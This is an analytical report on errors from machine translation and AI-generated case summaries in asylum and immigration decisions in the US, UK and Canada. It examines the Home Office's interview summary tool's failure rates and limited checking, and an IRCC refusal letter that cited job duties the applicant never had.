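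Samara Zuza, the volunteer translator who found the errors, thinks they caused the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. She was not referring to a final decision on his asylum claim. He left detention in May 2020, after he and Zuza had begun working together. Unlike the Pashto woman's "we", the errors in his form were obvious to anyone who reads English, yet the form still went to court. It was also harder to correct because he had dictated his answers, so there was no Portuguese page to compare with the English. Unless the app had saved the recording, a translator would have to ask him for his story again.

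Context also reports that translation apps have turned people's names into months. Ariel Koren, the group's founder, told the site that she had "countless examples of this nature". The mistake could happen in Spanish, where *julio* means July and Julio is a common man's name, and a wrong month can make a timeline look false. In another of Koren's cases, lawyers ran out of time because their app kept breaking down, and they missed an important detail in a woman's account of abuse. Muhammed Yaseen, an Afghan translator with the group, told Rest of World that the tools he had tried could not translate some military ranks and Dari words for relatives. Rank can be central to the claim of an Afghan who fears the Taliban because he served alongside American forces.

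Most of these reports date from 2023, and several of the cases are older. Current models are much better, as this year's Pashto and Dari test scores show. They would probably translate "mi jefe" correctly if they had the whole statement, but speech in an unfamiliar dialect, as in Carlos's case, is still harder for them.

### The 40% figure

Articles on the subject often cite a figure of 40%, which has two versions. In Rest of World, Yaseen predicts that at least 40% of asylum decisions will be wrong "if we rely on machines". In Context, Koren says that an unnamed translator in her group estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on "had encountered problems due to machine translation". Browning repeats Koren's version. Both versions probably come from the same man.

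The two versions describe different things. A wrong decision is much worse than a "problem", which could be a misspelled village name that someone corrects before filing. Yaseen's prediction is about a future in which nobody checks the software, while Koren's version is about past cases. Neither report gives a number of cases or defines "problem".

Even an exact count of the problems in one translator's files would be a poor guide to the rate among all applicants, because people in trouble are more likely to look for help. Suppose 1,000 Afghans apply for asylum and machine translation causes a problem in 50 of the applications, or 5%. If 40 of those 50 applicants contact a volunteer translators' group, along with 60 of the other 950, the volunteers see 100 cases, 40 of which have a problem. A volunteer could then truthfully report a rate of 40%, eight times the rate among all applicants.

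There is no official figure to replace it, largely because nobody has to record the use of software. The certificate has no space to note it. In August 2025, EOIR (2025) confirmed that it neither bans generative AI in immigration proceedings nor requires anyone to disclose it, although individual judges may set their own rules. Government use is just as hard to trace. According to Rest of World, large translation companies such as LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge have contracts with immigration agencies and advertise machine translation, and each agency decides whether to use it. The Justice Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not answer Context's questions. In Britain, Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when AI has summarized their case.

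Case outcomes would not show how common translation errors are either, because a denial records that two accounts differ, and the judge has no reason to mention an error that nobody has noticed. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of cases that applicants lost on credibility, along with a sample of successful cases, find the original statements and recordings, and pay bilingual readers to compare them with the English.

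### Refugees' social media posts

The certificate rule applies to what applicants file, but officials who look up an applicant's foreign-language posts on their own initiative can translate them however they like. In 2019, the news organization ProPublica reported on an internal USCIS manual that the International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained through a public records request. The manual described free online services from Google, Yahoo, Bing and others as "the most efficient approach" to translating such posts and gave step-by-step instructions for using Google Translate.

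The manual covered only "follow-to-join" refugees, whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States. The country admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of its refugee admissions that year. The manual acknowledged that online services might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or slang, and left officers to decide when to ask for an expert. But an officer who can't read the language has little basis for that decision, as Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told ProPublica.

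The agency had evidence of the problem. A draft review of one of its trials of social media checks concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". In a separate June 2016 review, officials found that two cases with possibly damaging posts had needed a native Arabic speaker and an expert on the region. ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's output with their own readings of casual tweets. An Urdu writer's remark that their parents had spanked them a lot and loved them a lot became "The beating is too big and the love is too windy". A satirical Persian question about Iranian officials, "Whose child lives in America?", became "When will you taste America?" Google Translate has improved greatly since 2019, but jokes still depend on events that a short post leaves out.

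A USCIS spokeswoman, Jessica Collins, replied that checking public social media was "a common sense measure" to strengthen vetting. The agency had also said it would not refuse a refugee because of social media information alone. But a mistranslated post can still make an officer read the rest of the file with suspicion. Advocates told ProPublica that rejected refugees usually receive few details of the reasons, so they could not easily identify a mistranslated post as the cause.

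USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether it used the manual's procedures for other refugees or was still using them at all. Later reports show that the government's use of such software has grown. Browning writes that ICE staff use Google Translate, that the border agency has built its own translation app, and that the State Department announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, many of whom presumably post in their own languages. Browning also describes a USCIS program, Asylum Text Analytics, that searches the written accounts in asylum applications for shared wording that may indicate copying. Machine translation could cause honest applicants to be wrongly suspected, because the same app may put the same stock phrases into different people's statements.

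### A ChatGPT translation in a British appeal

In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes a British First-tier Tribunal decision of 5 October 2026 on the appeal of a man whose protection claim the Home Office had refused. The evidence included a machine-translated letter from a witness, YR, who wrote that he had known the man in Egypt through political activity and that the man belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood.

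When Judge CJ Williams asked YR how he had drafted the letter, YR said that someone had helped him write it and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed that the last sentence looked like a chatbot's message to its user. It offered to turn the text into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral ("let me know and I can adjust it"). The judge asked directly about AI, and YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this rather than the solicitors who had filed the letter.

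YR's daughter was the kind of checker the American certificate assumes, a bilingual relative with both texts. Her father said she was making sure that the meaning was the same, yet a sentence with no counterpart in the Arabic stayed in the letter. She may have checked each line of the Arabic against the English, a method that finds omissions well but can easily miss additions. To find both, a checker also has to check each line of the English against the Arabic.

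The sentence was easy for the judge to spot because it made no sense in a letter from a witness. Nobody at the hearing identified an error in the rest of the translation. Mr Lack, who challenged YR's evidence, did not argue that the use of AI made it less reliable, since a person had also been involved. He objected that YR had claimed more about the man's political role than the man himself had. Translation software can create or widen a gap like that by strengthening a description, so the Arabic is worth checking before treating the difference as exaggeration.

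### Interpreters' errors

Machine translation should be compared with the help applicants would otherwise get, which is often an overworked interpreter or nobody. More than 85% of people in American immigration courts had limited English in 2009 (Everett, 2023). Some speak neither English nor the main language of their home country. Becker (2026) cites a Texas legal aid project's estimate that about 10% of its clients spoke an Indigenous language, and an Arizona immigration lawyer's estimate of 10% to 15%. EOIR's 2023 memo warned that speakers of different variants of such a language may not fully understand each other. An interpreter assigned for the right language may therefore still not fully understand the applicant.

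Interpreters' accuracy is hard to measure for the same reason software's is. Everett quotes the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson, who argues that only a bilingual transcript of a hearing can show whether the interpreting was faithful. UNHCR's audit of British interviews, like the 40% figure, counted problems of every size, but its auditors were outsiders who observed the interviews directly. Their findings do not support the idea that careful human interpreting is the normal alternative to software.

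The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003090* (2026) concerns a Somali man, DH, whose case closely resembles the Pashto woman's, although people made the errors. DH said he had been a driver for the Ministry of Internal Security and had fled after a caller from the armed group Al-Shabaab threatened to kill him. The Home Office accepted that he would be in danger if this was true but did not believe him. Its transcript of his asylum interview gave his employer as the "Ministry of Information" in one answer and the "Ministry of International Security" in another. The first-tier judge would not postpone the hearing so that someone could check the transcript against the recording, and dismissed the appeal in May 2025, partly because the judge found DH inconsistent about his employer.

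DH's side then obtained a certified translation of the recording. It showed that he had said "Ministry of Internal Security" in the interview, which the transcript left out, and that he had never said "Ministry of Information". The interpreter had said "International", and the transcript attributed the word to him. The Home Office conceded the point, and in February 2026 the Upper Tribunal set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing before a different judge, with none of the earlier findings preserved. The Upper Tribunal's decision also gets the ministry's name wrong in one paragraph, calling it "Internal Affairs".

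DH could prove the error because the Home Office had recorded his words in Somali. The Home Office had also relied on his screening interview, where, according to its notes, he said he drove for the police. It does not record screening interviews, so the new judge will have only the English notes of that interview.

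## The British Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews

Since 27 April 2026, Home Office asylum caseworkers have had a tool that uses a language model to write short summaries of interview transcripts like DH's. The transcript and summary are both in English, so comparing them takes time but doesn't require an interpreter. However, only Home Office staff can compare them, because the claimant never sees the summary.

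### The two tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses a finished interview transcript into a short document for the caseworker. According to the Home Office's evaluation, it is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case or remember it when they come back to it. In the 2024 pilot, the summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple.

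The companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, works like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, such as how the Iranian authorities treat people arrested at protests. The tool finds and summarizes relevant passages in the Home Office's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries and in its replies to earlier research requests. All asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the country notes are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries", and that the Home Office is slow to update the notes. The policy tool does give references, and caseworkers must open the full note before relying on an answer.

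Official documents say only that the tools use a large language model. Open Rights Group identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, accessed through a Microsoft service. The technology magazine WIRED names GPT-4, an older model from 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Both are far behind the best models of late 2026. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to switch models, and the error rates measured so far will no longer apply. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its error rates would have to be measured again.

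The Home Office has also refused to release the prompt, the written instructions for what the model should put in a summary. Instructions to give the main reasons for the claim will produce a different summary from instructions to list every date and named person. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the model left out a fact by mistake or because the Home Office told it to.

### The 2024 pilots

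The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units. One group of caseworkers used the tool, a comparison group worked without it, and both groups logged their cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
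| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analyzed | 26 | 39 |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office chose units based on availability rather than how typical they were. Some caseworkers said in interviews that they had saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript to look.

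Critics and ministers both quote the finding that 23% of users were "not fully confident" in the summaries. Alex Norris, the minister responsible for asylum, repeated the percentage in a written answer to Parliament on 20 April (*Asylum*, 2026) without giving the number of people behind it. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey, so 23% means six people. The second phase drew six replies, which the Home Office left out. Even if the 26 were typical of all users, the true share could be from about 11% to 42%. The favorable results are just as uncertain. About 20 of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 17 wanted to keep using the tool, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information.

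Those six people had doubts about summaries that had already passed a check by technical specialists, who read every summary before a caseworker saw it. The specialists removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. If the tool wrote one summary for each of the 334 logged cases, the specialists removed about 30. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, a trade-press article, quotes a description of these faults as "serious errors". The evaluation does not grade the faults by severity, so a removed summary may have included an invented arrest or only left out a minor date.

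The evaluation concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a dip sample from both groups, upheld similar proportions, and linked none of the faults they found to the tool. This result applies only to screened summaries, because a specialist read all of the language model's output during the pilot. Since April 2026 caseworkers have used the model without that specialist. The evaluation also does not give the number of decisions reviewed, so readers cannot judge how large a difference the reviewers could have missed.

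Matching the comparison group was also a low standard. The Home Office wants at least 75% of asylum decisions and interviews to score 1 or 2 for quality. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the chief inspector of borders, found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, including during the pilots.

The Home Office interviewed caseworkers to check for over-reliance on the summaries, and none of them thought a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker misled by a summary would not know it. The Home Office also compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for differences across all groups of claimants.

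### Checks since the rollout

The evaluation recommended that the Home Office fix the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitor it continuously at first and evaluate it fully afterwards. On 28 April, the day after the launch, Norris told Parliament that the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback.

The Home Office disclosed the results of the live checks in its replies to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after deployment, published on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Sam Illingworth (2026) reports them in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a post in his newsletter *Slow AI*. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the rate for all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%. If they concentrated on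 difficult cases, or on units where staff had complained, the true rate could be lower.

The other 19 summaries neither passed nor failed. The most likely explanation is that the first reviewer was unsure about them, since the Home Office sends every summary that fails "or is flagged" to a second review. In that case, 64 summaries (45 failed and 19 flagged) should have gone to a second review. The Home Office reported results for 56, so eight were perhaps still waiting.

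At the second review, 30 of the 56 failed, or 15% of the original 203. This is the lower of the two failure rates that Open Rights Group reports. If the 19 were the flagged summaries, at least 37 of the 56 had failed the first time, so the second reviewers must have overturned at least seven failures. They may have overturned 15 or more. Trained specialists therefore often disagreed about whether a summary was fit for use, as professional raters of translations do.

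The 15% figure is probably too low, because under the Home Office's procedure a second reviewer can reinstate a summary that a colleague wrongly failed, but nobody rechecks the 139 that passed. If the first reviewers wrongly passed one in twenty of those, the sample would contain another seven bad summaries, and the rate would rise from 15% to 18%.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by writing to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth cites a Home Office reply (FOI2026 10371) that the inbox received seven reports in four months. He argues that voluntary channels always under-report, so the number reflects how the inbox is used more than how accurate the summaries are. The sample supports him, because specialists found 45 failures in only 203 summaries, while caseworkers sent in seven reports about all the summaries they used. Some caseworkers may have noticed an error and worked from the transcript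 without reporting it, which would not harm the claimant, but others may not have noticed the errors.

The policy search tool gets even less checking. In April, Norris said that specialists were continuing to test it. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The only published evidence of the tool's accuracy comes from users in the pilot, who found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of those who answered the survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. Both figures reflect users' judgments rather than a measured error rate, and nobody has published a comparison of the tool's answers with the notes. The notes also change as conditions do, so a tool that is accurate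 one year may not be the next.

### How a summary can pass with an important fact missing

The specialists use a marking form with five criteria. In September, the Home Office explained in a reply to the same request that a summary fails if a specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for "consistency", meaning agreement with the facts in the transcript. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth noticed that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

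Suppose the summary of Leila's interview says that she joined the protests and that the police held her for two nights before releasing her. This is true and tells the caseworker what kind of case it is, but it omits that her father pledged his house to secure her release. An asylum claim must establish future danger, and if Leila broke the terms of her release by leaving Iran, the police have a reason to arrest her when she returns. A specialist could give this summary the lowest score for relevance and still have to pass it.

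The form catches some omissions, since a summary that left out the detention would hardly be useful for orientation. But the 22% probably understates how many summaries lack something important. In the pilot, missing information alone was enough for specialists to remove a summary. The 9% and the 22% therefore come from different standards, and Open Rights Group goes too far in treating the live rates as directly comparable with the pilot's. The live summaries may well be worse, since they failed more often even though the form is more lenient about omissions. But a summary could also fail the usefulness criterion for being badly organized, and the Home Office has not published a breakdown of the reasons.

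A caseworker given a failed summary may still make the right decision, because they may read the transcript and ignore the summary, or the fault may not affect the outcome. The live sample measures only the chance that the text contains an error, which is the first of the four factors in a wrong outcome.

### The estimate that specialists checked 0.3%

According to an Open Rights Group investigation, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated from April to July 2026. This percentage is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it generated. The department handles an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.29% of that.

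This estimate has two weaknesses. First, the tool started operating on 27 April, so it was in use for only a little over three months of the period. At the same monthly average, that is about 53,000 cases, which raises the share checked to 0.4%. Second, a case that the Home Office handles in a given month may not produce a summary that month, because the claimant may still be waiting for an interview or the caseworker may have read the transcript before the tool existed. So the number of summaries is probably well below 70,000.

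Even so, specialists checked only a small share of the summaries. If the tool had produced only 20,000, they would have checked 1% of them. At a failure rate of 15% to 22%, 3,000 to 4,400 of the 20,000 would have been unfit for use, and the specialists would have found at most 45 of those.

The small share does not make the failure rate unreliable, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the total. A sample of 203 summaries gives nearly the same margin of error for a total of 20,000 as for 70,000. The share does matter to individual claimants, though. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it could reach a caseworker, but in live use a claimant with a bad summary has roughly a one in a hundred chance, or less, that a specialist will look at it.

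### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

Ministers' main answer is that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that they cannot use the tool to decide one. He also said the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods of the pilot studies. According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and only help caseworkers find their way around interview records and policy information.

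A bad summary does little damage if every caseworker reads every transcript carefully. Illingworth argues that such careful reading is hard to reconcile with ministers' other claim, that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. The pilot measured the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so the time saved is reading time. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

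Another possible explanation is that a caseworker reads the whole transcript once, then uses the summary instead of rereading it when returning to the case weeks later to write the decision. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Knowing the outline also makes a long document quicker to read.

The length of the transcripts could help show whether caseworkers read them in full, but the evaluation gives no average. At 250 words a minute, a 50-page transcript with 300 words per page takes an hour to read. If that was the typical length, caseworkers who finished in 49 minutes must have skipped parts. If the typical transcript had 30 pages, a full reading would take 36 minutes and leave time to reread difficult passages. The Home Office could publish the page counts, or use its computer records to check how long caseworkers keep transcripts open.

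Caseworkers can also follow the rule to read everything and still let a summary's error into a decision. Open Rights Group noted in its June briefing that nothing requires them to compare the summary with the transcript. A caseworker might read Leila's transcript in June and write the decision in August with only the summary open. If the transcript reads "Perhaps three men came" but the summary reads "Three men came", the refusal letter would quote her as certain about a number she had guessed.

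The Home Office's routine quality assurance does not cover the summaries either, as Turley confirmed in August, according to Illingworth. It covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. Norris referred to this check when an MP asked how the department keeps faulty summaries away from caseworkers. Open Rights Group reports both that summaries get no quality assurance and that specialists sampled 203 of them. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the sampling is separate from the monthly check that the department requires.

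Tuckett's inspection gives reason to doubt that caseworkers have time for careful checking. The inspectors interviewed staff at three decision-making units, surveyed 262 caseworkers and 69 technical specialists, and examined 102 cases decided between January 2024 and June 2025. They found that managers concentrated on output targets without giving quality equal emphasis. The Home Office had also lowered its entry standards in rushed recruitment campaigns and shortened the training. The inspection ended before the summary tool went live, so it is not evidence about the tool, but it describes the working conditions of the people whom ministers rely on to catch the tool's errors. The minister cited a general course called "AI for all" as training on AI, and Open Rights Group says he gave no details of its content or length.

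It isn't clear whether the tools have made the system faster. When the government announced in April 2025 that it would expand their use, the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision making* reported savings of 23 and 37 minutes, which add up to an hour per case. Since April 2026, the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%, according to Open Rights Group's analysis of official data. Staff numbers, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not show that the summaries slowed anyone down. There were also fewer cases left to decide, because the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026. The summary tool can explain little of that drop, because it was in use for only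 the last two months of the year.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

According to Open Rights Group's announcement, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the group asked barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson whether the Home Office's use of the tools was lawful. They finished their opinion before the summary tool went live, so their evidence about accuracy comes from the pilots.

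*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (Open Rights Group, 2026) starts from what a caseworker has to decide. A refugee must have a "well-founded" fear of persecution, and the law requires the decision-maker to consider all the material facts about the applicant's account and the country. One tool deals with the account and the other with the country information. The barristers stress that both tools write new text instead of indexing or sorting the existing documents. If a search index misses a page, the page itself is unchanged, but a summary gives the caseworker a different account that may omit a crucial fact.

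They then criticize the evidence that the tools are accurate. The Home Office published the 9% figure without explaining what counted as accurate or what standard it was aiming for. Nobody outside the department knows whether the removed summaries contained fabrications or other kinds of error. The evaluation of the policy search tool measured only how confident users felt. Two of the 39 people surveyed (5%) said they were not confident in its accuracy.

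In their opinion, the barristers identify several likely breaches of the law. They think the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about the tools. Applicants who cannot see a summary cannot correct false statements about themselves in it, which may breach data protection law. The barristers question whether the department has met its legal duty to consider the effects on equality, because the pilot was too small to compare most groups of claimants. According to EIN, they argue that the Home Office may have had a heightened duty to investigate how the tools perform before using them in asylum decisions. They conclude that the department is not following the government's own AI Playbook, or that there are serious concerns that it is not.

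The opinion is advice to a campaign group that wants both tools suspended, and no court has to follow it. The complaint about notice has become stronger since March, because Turley confirmed in writing in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell asylum seekers when it has used AI on their claims. The Home Office could easily correct this by sending the claimant the summary along with the transcript. The claimant already has the right to point out mistakes in the transcript, and she is better placed than any specialist to notice that the summary omits the pledged house.

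The complaint about accuracy is harder to judge, because some errors are inevitable and caseworkers also forget or misread things when they work from a transcript alone. The pilot didn't measure how often they do. A fair test would have specialists mark the AI summaries and caseworkers' own notes on the same form, without knowing which were which, as the Australian regulator did with its staff's summaries.

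### The borders inspector and the search for a wrong decision

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to ask the chief inspector of borders to inspect the tools. The Home Office says it has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", but it has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout. In October 2026, WIRED reported that the inspector's office had asked the group for more information while drawing up its list of topics for next year. The inspector's office told WIRED that it knew of the concerns but could not confirm which topics it was considering. It also pointed to its finding last year that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. The data protection regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received.

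None of these accounts identifies a claimant who was wrongly refused or wrongly granted asylum because of an interview summary. The closest case involves a Moroccan woman who said she had fled with her child after a forced child marriage, rape and years of severe abuse. The Home Office refused her claim, and in July 2026 a judge accused it of relying on a document that AI had invented. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that the judge found that key government evidence did not exist. WIRED did not say whether either tool was involved.

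Success rates on appeal cover every kind of mistake, so they don't help identify refusals caused by errors in AI summaries. A refusal letter gives reasons that may come from the transcript, the summary or both. A claimant who recognizes a false statement in her letter can show that it contradicts the transcript, but not that the summary caused it, because she has never seen the summary and may not know that there was one.

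The Home Office has the transcript, the summary and the decision for every case, so it could search for such errors itself. It could start with the 45 summaries that failed the first check. A specialist could check whether each decision includes any statement that is in the summary but not in the transcript, and whether any important answer in the transcript is missing from both the summary and the decision.

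## A Canadian residence refusal based on invented job duties

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused a scientist's application for permanent residence because of job duties she had never performed. The refusal may be traceable to a false statement in a summary. Critics of the British summary tool have not found a refusal they can trace this way.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence in late February, about a year after she applied. Adé, who is from France, has a doctorate in the immunology of aging from Sorbonne University and was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. IRCC told her that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The refusal letter described her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot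 panels, programming and troubleshooting". Her application listed no such duties. The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March, and Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) retells it in detail, although its headline wrongly calls her Nigerian.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter said that IRCC had used generative AI to support the processing of her application. The Star thought this was the first such disclosure in a Canadian immigration refusal. The Star, as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, reported that the disclaimer also said an officer had verified all the generated content and that IRCC had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision.

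Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The department told the Star that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, also mentions the reopening. Later coverage does not give the outcome.

### What the officer's check missed

The officer could have caught this error without an interpreter or scientific training by reading Adé's application, which would have shown that she did not build robot panels. Either nobody checked the text, the officer read it without comparing it with her application, or the officer compared it with a document that wasn't hers.

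A quick reading of the generated text might even have reassured the officer, because the refusal followed logically from the false list of duties. The officer had to decide whether Adé's duties matched the job she claimed, and an electrician's duties do not match a health scientist's job. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons support the decision would approve such a letter. An email asking Adé about the robot panels would also have exposed the mistake.

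A less absurd error would have been harder to catch. If the refusal letter had given her a laboratory technician's duties, such as preparing samples and maintaining equipment, an officer would have had little reason to doubt them. Adé might have appeared to have exaggerated her job, and her lawyer would have had to argue about the wording of her employer's letter.

Officers may also have little time to compare texts. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a Toronto immigration lawyer, cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application for a temporary visa or permit, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. At 250 words a minute, an officer could read fewer than 500 words in that time. Permanent residence applications like Adé's may get more time, so the figure can't establish how long an officer spent on hers.

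Adé could catch the error because the false duties appeared in her letter. Under IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department also sends the officer's decision notes to many refused applicants, including most permanent residence applicants, although it may remove parts of the notes. Applicants who get specific reasons can compare them with what they submitted. But Moayyed says that many of her clients get generic refusals that have nothing to do with their evidence, and these give them little to check.

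### What caused the error

Vukelic believes that AI invented the duties. "Somehow, it hallucinated my client's job description," he told the Star, adding that he would love to see what the officer saw. He inferred this from the letter, but several later accounts present it as fact, including the headline on Slashdot. The disclaimer shows that software generated some of the content, but the published accounts don't show whether that included the duties. IRCC's published reply doesn't explain where the duties came from. If generative AI had no part in the decision, a person wrote the false duties or accepted them from another source.

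At least four explanations fit the public facts, and IRCC's own records could show which is right.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| A language model made up the duties | The words are in the model's output but in none of the documents it received |
| An officer or a program used another applicant's file | The words are in that person's application |
| Staff had put someone else's document in Adé's file | The document is still there, under another name |
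| An officer reused text from an earlier refusal | The words are in an older letter |

The wording makes a mix-up at least as plausible as invention. A language model summarizing a document usually makes errors close to the subject, such as a wrong date or an exaggerated duty. A model that had received Adé's application would be unlikely to write about robot panels, but the phrase would suit a reference letter for someone who assembles industrial equipment. A model can still make an error that large if the document fails to load or someone enters the wrong occupation in the request.

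If IRCC mixed up two files, it sent Adé part of another applicant's work history and might have judged that applicant on a description of immunology research. The department could check by searching its files for the phrase about robot panels.

### What the department lets its AI do

IRCC's first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in the same month as the refusal, divides uses of AI into three levels of risk. Low-risk uses are administrative tasks "not part of the decision-making process", such as sorting applications, creating summaries and producing documents. Medium-risk tools inform officers, for example by spotting anomalies or flagging simple files for a quick decision. These tools may recommend options, but they may never refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC considers fully autonomous AI too risky to adopt.

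The same view of summaries appears in IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister dated 12 February. According to the note, IRCC does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications" but does use it to create summaries. Both statements can be true only if a summary of an applicant's file does not support the decision on it. In November 2024, an answer to Parliament ruled out only "external" generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, according to openparliament.ca (2024).

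IRCC has a reason for the distinction, since an officer who gets a summary still has to weigh the facts and can check each one against the file. But if software wrote the list of Adé's duties, it supplied the one fact the refusal depended on. The danger of a summary depends on its use, so a summary of an applicant's work history should be in a different risk category from a summary of an email about office hours.

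In *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), Karina Juma similarly objects that if software presents information in a way that leads an officer to a different outcome, it is in effect making a recommendation. Juma co-founded the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally, a nonprofit that lawyers launched in October 2025.

Under the strategy, AI-generated information used in administrative processes will be "rigorously validated against reliable sources", which for a work history means the employer's letter. But the strategy does not specify who will do this, how long it should take or whether the officer must record it. IRCC mentions internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing, and says it follows the government-wide Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

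IRCC also promises to identify the system that produced any AI output, but the published accounts of Adé's letter don't name one. Staff aren't allowed to enter personal information into public AI tools, which would rule out ordinary ChatGPT if they followed the rules. Early in 2026 the department launched its own chatbot, IRCC Assistant (Beta), for writing, editing, summarizing and analysis. The timing is consistent with an officer having used it on her file, but nobody has confirmed this.

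The department has kept to its position since the case became public, telling New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. It has also confirmed that AI generates summaries for officers, according to the outlet's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*.

### How the Federal Court treats software that condenses files

If IRCC had not reopened the file, Adé could have asked the Federal Court to review the refusal. The court considers whether the process was fair and whether the officer's reasons justify the result. It can send the case back for a new decision, but it does not decide the application itself. Its leading cases so far concern an older tool called Chinook, not generative AI summaries.

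Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel, takes applicants' data from IRCC's case system and displays it so that officers can read it quickly. Officers have used it since 2018, but most immigration lawyers first heard of it in July 2021, when an IRCC official described it in an affidavit in the court case of Abigail Ocran, whose study permit IRCC had refused. Part of the program sorts information such as age and marital status into columns. Another part offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt, as Justice Battista explained in a ruling quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

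IRCC says that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. Mach writes that Chinook reduced pages of documents to a few lines and that officers using it did not review complete applications. Battista noted that officers can open the application materials while they use Chinook. Officers can therefore read the whole file, but the program does not ensure that they do.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) summarizes the leading ruling, *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464), in which a man challenged the refusal of his work permit, arguing that the officer had relied on AI through Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023 FC 719), another applicant argued that Chinook made the process unfair.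 Justice Ahmed rejected the argument because the man had no evidence that the program had caused the officer to leave out a key consideration.

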